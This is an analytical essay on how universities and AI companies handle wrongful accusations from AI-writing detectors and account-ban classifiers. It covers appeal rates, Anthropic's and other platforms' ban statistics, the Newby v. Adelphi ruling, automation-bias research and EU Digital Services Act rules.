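Baylor University let Turnitin's AI detection feature expire at the end of December 2023 after consulting its faculty senate and honour council. The university said there was too much uncertainty, much of it about accuracy (Baylor University, *Turnitin AI Expiration*). In *Comparing Notes*, Pike (2024) told colleagues at other universities that Virginia Tech had decided not to provide a detector because of "demonstrated unreliability" and the possible consequences of false positives.

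Vanderbilt's 750 papers are a good reason not to punish students on a flag alone. Whether to run a detector at all depends on what follows a flag and how common AI writing is. Suppose a detector catches 85% of AI essays with a 1% false-positive rate, and the university considers punishing an innocent student 20 times as bad as missing an AI essay. If it punishes every flagged student, the detector does more good than harm only when AI wrote at least 19% of the papers. If it first holds the inquiry described above, that threshold falls to about 0.8%. ChatGPT appeared only in late November 2022, so hardly any of that year's papers could have been AI-written, and a detector would have done more harm than good under either policy. With the levels of AI writing that Turnitin has reported since, a detector could be worthwhile at a university that inquires first.

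That calculation compares the detector only with doing nothing. The British criteria require a health service to consider every other way of managing the disease before it starts screening. Vanderbilt recommends that its instructors use alternatives to AI detectors, including clear rules on AI use, in-class writing, and assignments about topics discussed in class. If these prevent most of the misuse, there is little left to detect, and even a small number of false flags may be too many.

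Switching off the detector doesn't end accusations, however. Vanderbilt tells instructors who suspect AI use to compare the essay with the student's earlier work, look for false facts and invented sources, and talk to the student. These are sensible steps, but an instructor who starts with a hunch about style may be using a worse screening test than the detector the university abandoned. The admissions officers who judged essays by eye had a likelihood ratio of only about 2, if the detector the researchers compared them with was right. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* says a detector provides "information, not an indictment", and the same is true of an instructor's suspicion.

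## Human review and appeals

Appeals reduce the harm of wrongful accusations by giving the operator a chance to correct them. How much they help depends on how many wrongly accused people appeal, how often they win, and what they lose while they wait.

### How appeals change the threshold

Let a be the probability that a wrongly accused person appeals and r the probability that the appeal succeeds. Part of W, the harm of a wrongful accusation, is lasting harm (L) that a successful appeal removes, such as a mark on a student's record. The rest is harm suffered while waiting (D), which no later decision can undo. With appeals, the expected harm is:

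W = (1 − a × r) × L + D

If half of the wrongly accused people appeal and 80% of those who appeal win, a × r is 40%, so 60% of the lasting harm remains. The table applies this to the school that considers a wrongful accusation 20 times as bad as a missed case, assuming that 18 of those 20 units are lasting harm.

| Appeal system | Mistakes corrected | Remaining W | Bar for acting | Likelihood ratio needed at a 10% base rate |
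|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 95% | 180 |
| 10% appeal, half of them win | 5% | 19.1 | 95% | 172 |
| 50% appeal, 80% of them win | 40% | 12.8 | 93% | 115 |
| 90% appeal, 90% of them win | 81% | 5.4 | 84% | 49 |

An appeal system that hardly anyone uses barely changes how much evidence a school should require before accusing a student. Even a system that corrects four mistakes in ten doesn't justify accusing students on much weaker evidence. A school that lowers its threshold because "students can always appeal" therefore needs to know both a and r.

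An average appeal rate can also mislead. Suppose half of all wrongly accused students appeal, but only 10% of those on student visas do, because they fear drawing attention. If 80% of their appeals succeed, they still face 18.6 units of harm, and a 93% threshold is too low for them. A lower threshold also sends more cases to the same reviewers, who then have less time for each, so r may fall just as the school starts to rely on it.

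Appeals do little for someone whose request an AI model wrongly refuses, because the appeal would usually take longer than finding the answer elsewhere. They matter most for bans and misconduct findings, where most of the harm is lasting.

### What Anthropic's ban figures measure

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and bans overturned on appeal. In the second half of 2024, it banned 1.1 million accounts and overturned 1,500 of the bans. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million and overturned 42,000.

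| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Early 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| Late 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Early 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

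The share of appeals that succeeded fell in early 2025, when Anthropic banned the fewest accounts, then rose to almost 11% a year later. Between the last two periods, bans grew nearly eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold.

Neither the 10.6% nor the 0.37% measures the share of bans that were wrong. People who appeal are not a random sample of those banned, and the count of overturned bans leaves out wrongly banned users who never appeal or who lose their appeals. Two hypothetical companies that each ban one million accounts could publish identical figures and have different error rates.

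| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent accounts banned | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Innocent users who appeal | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Innocent users who win | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Misusers who appeal, all unsuccessfully | 35,000 | 30,000 |
| Published overturn rate | 10% | 10% |
| Published share of bans overturned | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Actual share of bans that are wrong | 1% | 10% |

Company B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its users are less likely to appeal and its reviewers are less likely to believe them. If every overturned ban was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in early 2026. The published totals don't give a useful upper limit, because users did not appeal about 11 million bans.

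The jump in 2026 has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have banned more innocent users as enforcement grew, its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes, or the mix of bans may have changed. From late 2025, Anthropic described its published figures as including violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, while earlier descriptions mentioned only the usage policy. A user banned over location may find it easier to prove a mistake than one banned over the purpose of a conversation. The share of bans that were wrong would have roughly tripled if wrongly banned users had remained equally likely to appeal and win, but no published evidence shows that their likelihood stayed the same.

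The company could estimate how often it bans accounts wrongly by auditing a random sample of, say, 1,000 bans, whether or not the users appealed. It would mix these with accounts it hadn't banned, and reviewers who didn't know which were which would judge each one. If they found 20 wrongful bans, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence range of 1.2% to 3.1%. For 11.4 million bans, that range would mean 140,000 to 350,000 wrongly banned accounts. Each ground for a ban needs its own sample, because a large number of accurate bans for mass-produced spam accounts could keep the overall error rate low even if many cybersecurity bans were wrong.

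This audit measures the share of bans that are wrong. To calculate the false-positive rate, the company would also need the number of innocent accounts checked. An audit can uncover many errors that appeals miss. When Michigan reviewed fraud findings that nobody had appealed, the agency reversed 70% of them.

### Figures from other companies

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate data files that cover only activity in the EU. Those files count some warnings as suspensions of service, so their totals can't be compared directly with Anthropic's count of bans.

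Social media companies and online shops publish more data on appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Rates vary widely between companies. For the second half of 2025, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates reversal rates of 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. The post calls this rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's. A high rate may come from careless first decisions, careful reviewers, or users who appeal only when they have a good case.

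Outside review is another way to check suspensions, but it covers very few cases. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews decisions by six social media platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 5,000 eligible account-suspension disputes in the year to March 2026. The platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them, and the centre overturned 35% of those suspensions. The platforms may have supplied content more often when it supported their decisions, so the 35% rate can't be applied to the other disputes.

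When a platform sends nothing, the centre usually decides for the user by default. About 88% of all its decisions, including these defaults, went against the platforms, compared with 59% of the decisions in which its staff saw the content. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a similar rate of 85.5% for outside disputes in late 2025. Much of that 85.5% may reflect missing evidence instead of bad moderation.

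### Newby v. Adelphi

Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University shows how a formal appeal can fail to correct anything. On 20 November 2024, Newby met with the professor who had given his essay a zero three days earlier and denied that AI had written it. The professor filed a violation report the same day, based on Turnitin's score of 100%, and Newby sent the academic integrity officer written objections with the two contrary detector results.

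On 3 December the officer wrote to Newby that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend the plagiarism workshop. The professor, surprised, emailed Newby the next day that he had expected the officer's team to "make their own decision", and that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. The office had treated the professor's report as the decision he expected the office to make.

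Newby appealed on 5 December, complaining that he had not received a fair hearing or the adviser promised in the university's code of conduct. The same officer rejected the appeal two days later, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence and reasoning sufficient.

Marber, the judge, could not retry the case, because private universities in New York have broad discretion over discipline. Courts review only whether they acted arbitrarily or failed to substantially follow their own rules. She annulled the finding on several grounds. The professor's email undermined the accusation on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had given Newby no chance to consult an adviser of his choice, and the officer had not considered the contrary detector results. The same person had also decided both the case and the appeal, which made the promised right to appeal meaningless.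 Marber rejected Adelphi's argument that only its separate academic integrity code applied, holding that the code of conduct also covered plagiarism.

The ruling is narrower than some of the publicity suggested. The court did not decide whether Turnitin was accurate or whether a detector score alone could ever support a finding of misconduct. It faulted Adelphi for ignoring the other detectors but did not hold that they were right. A university that gave the student an adviser, considered all the evidence and sent the appeal to somebody new might well win while relying on the same score. The decision comes from a trial-level court, so courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student Accused of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to private schools, concludes that someone uninvolved in the first decision should hear the appeal.

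Later cases in 2026 have added little law so far. A University of Michigan student was put on disciplinary probation and had to write a 1,000-word reflective essay for alleged AI use. She sued, arguing that instructors could mistake writing traits related to her disabilities for AI. In July the judge refused to let her sue anonymously but did not rule on the accusation, Reason reports. Students may decide not to go to court if they must attach their names to an accusation of cheating. In October, Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a University of Houston-Downtown student had won an appeal within the university against an F for alleged AI use.

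### Do reviewers correct the classifier or defer to it?

A new reviewer helps only if they can recognise a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists judged about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

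If appeal reviewers corrected mistakes at those rates, r would be between 0.2 and 0.46. If half of the wrongly accused people appealed, 77% to 90% of the lasting harm would remain. Misconduct reviewers may do better or worse than radiologists, but a school shouldn't assume that r is 0.8 just because a human signs the decision.

People do not always defer to a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could draw on the call and the family's records, while an instructor with only the essay and the score has much less information for judging whether the score is wrong.

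*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, but the combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI. This suggests that human review is more useful for a flagged conversation, which a specialist can read and understand, than for an essay's style.

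Reviewers can look at the evidence before they see the score. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, and took no longer. However, they agreed with the AI less whether it was right or wrong, so this order reduces deference but doesn't guarantee better decisions.

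*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provides more direct support. It reports an experiment in which 199 people judged the nutritional content of meals. Participants who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so reviewers under time pressure may try to skip the extra step.

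None of these experiments involved accusations of misuse, where reviewers may also worry about embarrassing a colleague or clearing a dangerous user. An operator can measure its own r by slipping cases with known answers into the appeal queue and counting how many the reviewers clear. These could be essays written under supervision that the detector wrongly flagged.

If each appeal took ten minutes to review, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 would have required about 64 reviewers working full-time throughout. A company with too few reviewers has to automate some reviews or make people wait, and an automated review that relies on the original classifier will probably repeat its mistakes.

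### When another safeguard is worth its cost

American courts have a standard way to decide how much procedure a person is owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the government had stopped without first holding a hearing. The court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. In simplified form:

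add the safeguard if the reduction in the risk of error × the harm of an error > the cost of the safeguard

Suppose 10% of a school's accused students are innocent and an independent hearing would clear 80% of those innocent students. The hearing would then prevent a wrongful finding in 8% of cases. If each wrongful finding does 18 units of lasting harm, the hearing prevents 1.4 units per case on average, so it is worthwhile unless the staff time, stress and wrongly cleared guilty students do more harm than that. For a refused chatbot reply, which does one unit of harm, the same hearing would prevent only 0.08 units.

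The court ruled against Eldridge, holding that written submissions beforehand and a full hearing afterwards were enough, partly because the benefits decision rested mostly on medical reports and he could recover missed payments if he won. But the wait for a final decision exceeded a year, and Justice Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure. Back payments could replace the lost income but not repair that kind of harm, so D needs separate attention.

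As with Anthropic's figures, the reversal rates in the court's case depended on the denominator, ranging from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of certain appealed decisions. The court concluded that such statistics alone rarely measure the fairness of a procedure.

The *Mathews* test applies to government bodies, including public universities. Private universities such as Adelphi and AI companies are not bound by it but can still use it as a guide. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, objected soon after the ruling that under the test, procedure matters only for preventing errors, which neglects the dignity of being heard. A student may reasonably want to answer an accusation in person even if the meeting is unlikely to change the result.

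In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist and lawyer Steven Shavell explains when appeals are better than spending more on every first decision. He notes that the parties often know whether the decision was wrong. If appeals succeed more often against mistaken decisions than correct ones, a suitable cost of appealing can lead people to appeal mistaken decisions but not correct ones. The institution then has to re-examine only a small group of cases.

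Students accused of using AI know whether they did, so their decisions to appeal can help separate the innocent from the guilty. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, the school flags 850 AI essays and 90 human ones. Suppose it accuses every flagged student, and clearing their name is worth 18 units to each. An innocent student has an 80% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth 14.4 units to her. A guilty student has a 10% chance, so an appeal is worth 1.8 units to her. If the burden of appealing is five units for each student, only the innocent students appeal.

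| | Appeals cost 5 units | Appeals cost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent students who appeal | 90 | 90 |
| Guilty students who appeal | 0 | 850 |
| Innocent students cleared | 72 | 72 |
| Guilty students cleared | 0 | 85 |
| Overturn rate | 80% | 17% |

The accuracy of the first decisions and of the reviewers is the same in both columns, so a high overturn rate can be a sign that appeals are working. When appeals are free, more than half of the students the reviewers clear are guilty.

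A cash fee would be a bad way to apply this, because a poor student may be unable to pay five units that a rich student would hardly notice. A school could instead require a detailed account of how the student researched and wrote the essay, which takes much less effort for a student who did the work. Shavell's mechanism also fails if the accused can't tell whether the decision was wrong. Belo, the Argentine firm that lost its Claude accounts, didn't know which rule it had supposedly broken, so it couldn't judge its chances on appeal.

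Platforms can also deter weak appeals by punishing abuse. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in late 2025, nearly all at YouTube. OpenAI likewise warns that it may act against misuse of its complaints process. If reviewers often mistake honest appeals for unfounded ones, this threat discourages wrongly flagged users from appealing.

### The European rules

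The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users more specific rights. If a hosting service, which stores information at users' request, suspends an account over that information, it must explain why by the day the suspension starts (Council of the EU, 2022). The explanation must give the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

Users of online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' information public, also have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days and charges them little or nothing. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to obey the decision.

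How far these rights cover AI services is disputed. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts, and an online platform where it offers public custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. They say private conversations don't meet the platform definition because ChatGPT doesn't make them public. Joan Barata, a law scholar quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the law's three main categories.

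OpenAI and Anthropic apply the EU Digital Services Act to only some of their services and decisions. OpenAI's 2025 report covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the Act's complaint rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act. A person who built a public custom GPT therefore has a clearer right to complain about its removal than someone who lost an account over a private conversation. The duty to give reasons may not cover a ban for using Claude from an unsupported country, because that duty concerns information the user provided.

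On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. From January 2027, OpenAI will therefore have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The designation alone doesn't give banned users an outside appeal, since that right belongs to users of online platforms. Appeals Centre Europe accepts no disputes about AI chatbots. The audits could still help if they included random samples of bans.

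The law already requires services to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal measure, but it gave no error rate, so readers can't tell how often the model is wrong.

A separate law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It allows these decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires them, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. The regulation protects individuals, so it could cover a student or a chatbot user, but not a company such as Belo.

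Adding a token human reviewer does not exempt a decision from the EU's rule on automated decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. In the same year, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, producing a detector score might count if a university almost always follows it.

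### What an effective appeal includes

To appeal, a person must first receive notice in time to act on it, and many of Michigan's fraud notices did not reach people in time. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users of the details and reasons for its decision, while the European rules, where they apply, require reasons. The notice should name the rule at issue and the possible penalty, and explain how to reply.

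The accused also needs to see the evidence. A school can disclose the full detector report, the product's version and its measured false-positive rate. An AI company can identify the conversations that led to a ban without revealing the classifier's score or threshold. Abusers would learn little from this, because they already know what they typed, while an honest user could explain that their account was hacked or show a contract for security testing.

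Someone who took no part in the first decision should decide the appeal and have the authority to reverse that decision. This reviewer should read the evidence and record a provisional view before seeing the classifier's score or the first reviewer's conclusion. Corroborating evidence, such as drafts or an oral examination, gives the reviewer a basis for judgment other than the classifier's output.

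Operators should have to meet deadlines, as the accused do. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which may be acceptable when the appeal is over a deleted photo but not when a firm's business depends on its account. Anthropic tells banned users that replies are taking longer than normal and gives no date. A school could cancel a penalty automatically if it misses its deadline. An AI company could do the same for minor violations but not for dangerous ones, because attackers could flood the queue with appeals and wait to be let back in.

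Suspending the penalty during an appeal removes most of the waiting harm. A school loses little by letting a student register for courses or graduate provisionally, because it can correct the record later. For an AI company, the right choice depends on the probability of misuse, p:

restore access during the appeal if (1 − p) × D ≥ p × the harm a misuser would do in that time

If 90% of people who appeal are misusers, restoring full access during an appeal is worthwhile only if a misuser would do at most a ninth of the harm that waiting does to an innocent user. Partial access is easier to justify. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, though it may restrict this depending on the violation. If the risk is confined to one subject, a company could block only that subject until it decides the appeal, as with the graduated responses described earlier.

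Finally, a successful appeal should clear the record, as Marber's order did for Newby, although she did not award the tuition and costs he had asked for. An AI company would have to delete the mistaken flags from the account's history so that they don't count towards a later ban, and restore whatever the user lost. When OpenAI wrongly suspended a batch of accounts in June 2026, it restored them without waiting for appeals and dealt with lost subscriptions and credits, according to Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026).

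In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained that OpenAI had restored the accounts of users who had not appealed, while those who had appealed at once and lost stayed banned. Support disputed that Madbaron's account belonged to the same batch of bans, saying that it was banned a day earlier and that staff had reviewed the case manually. Support also confirmed that it could not start a second review after a final decision. An operator that discovers a fault should reopen every decision the fault could have affected, including appeals it has already refused.
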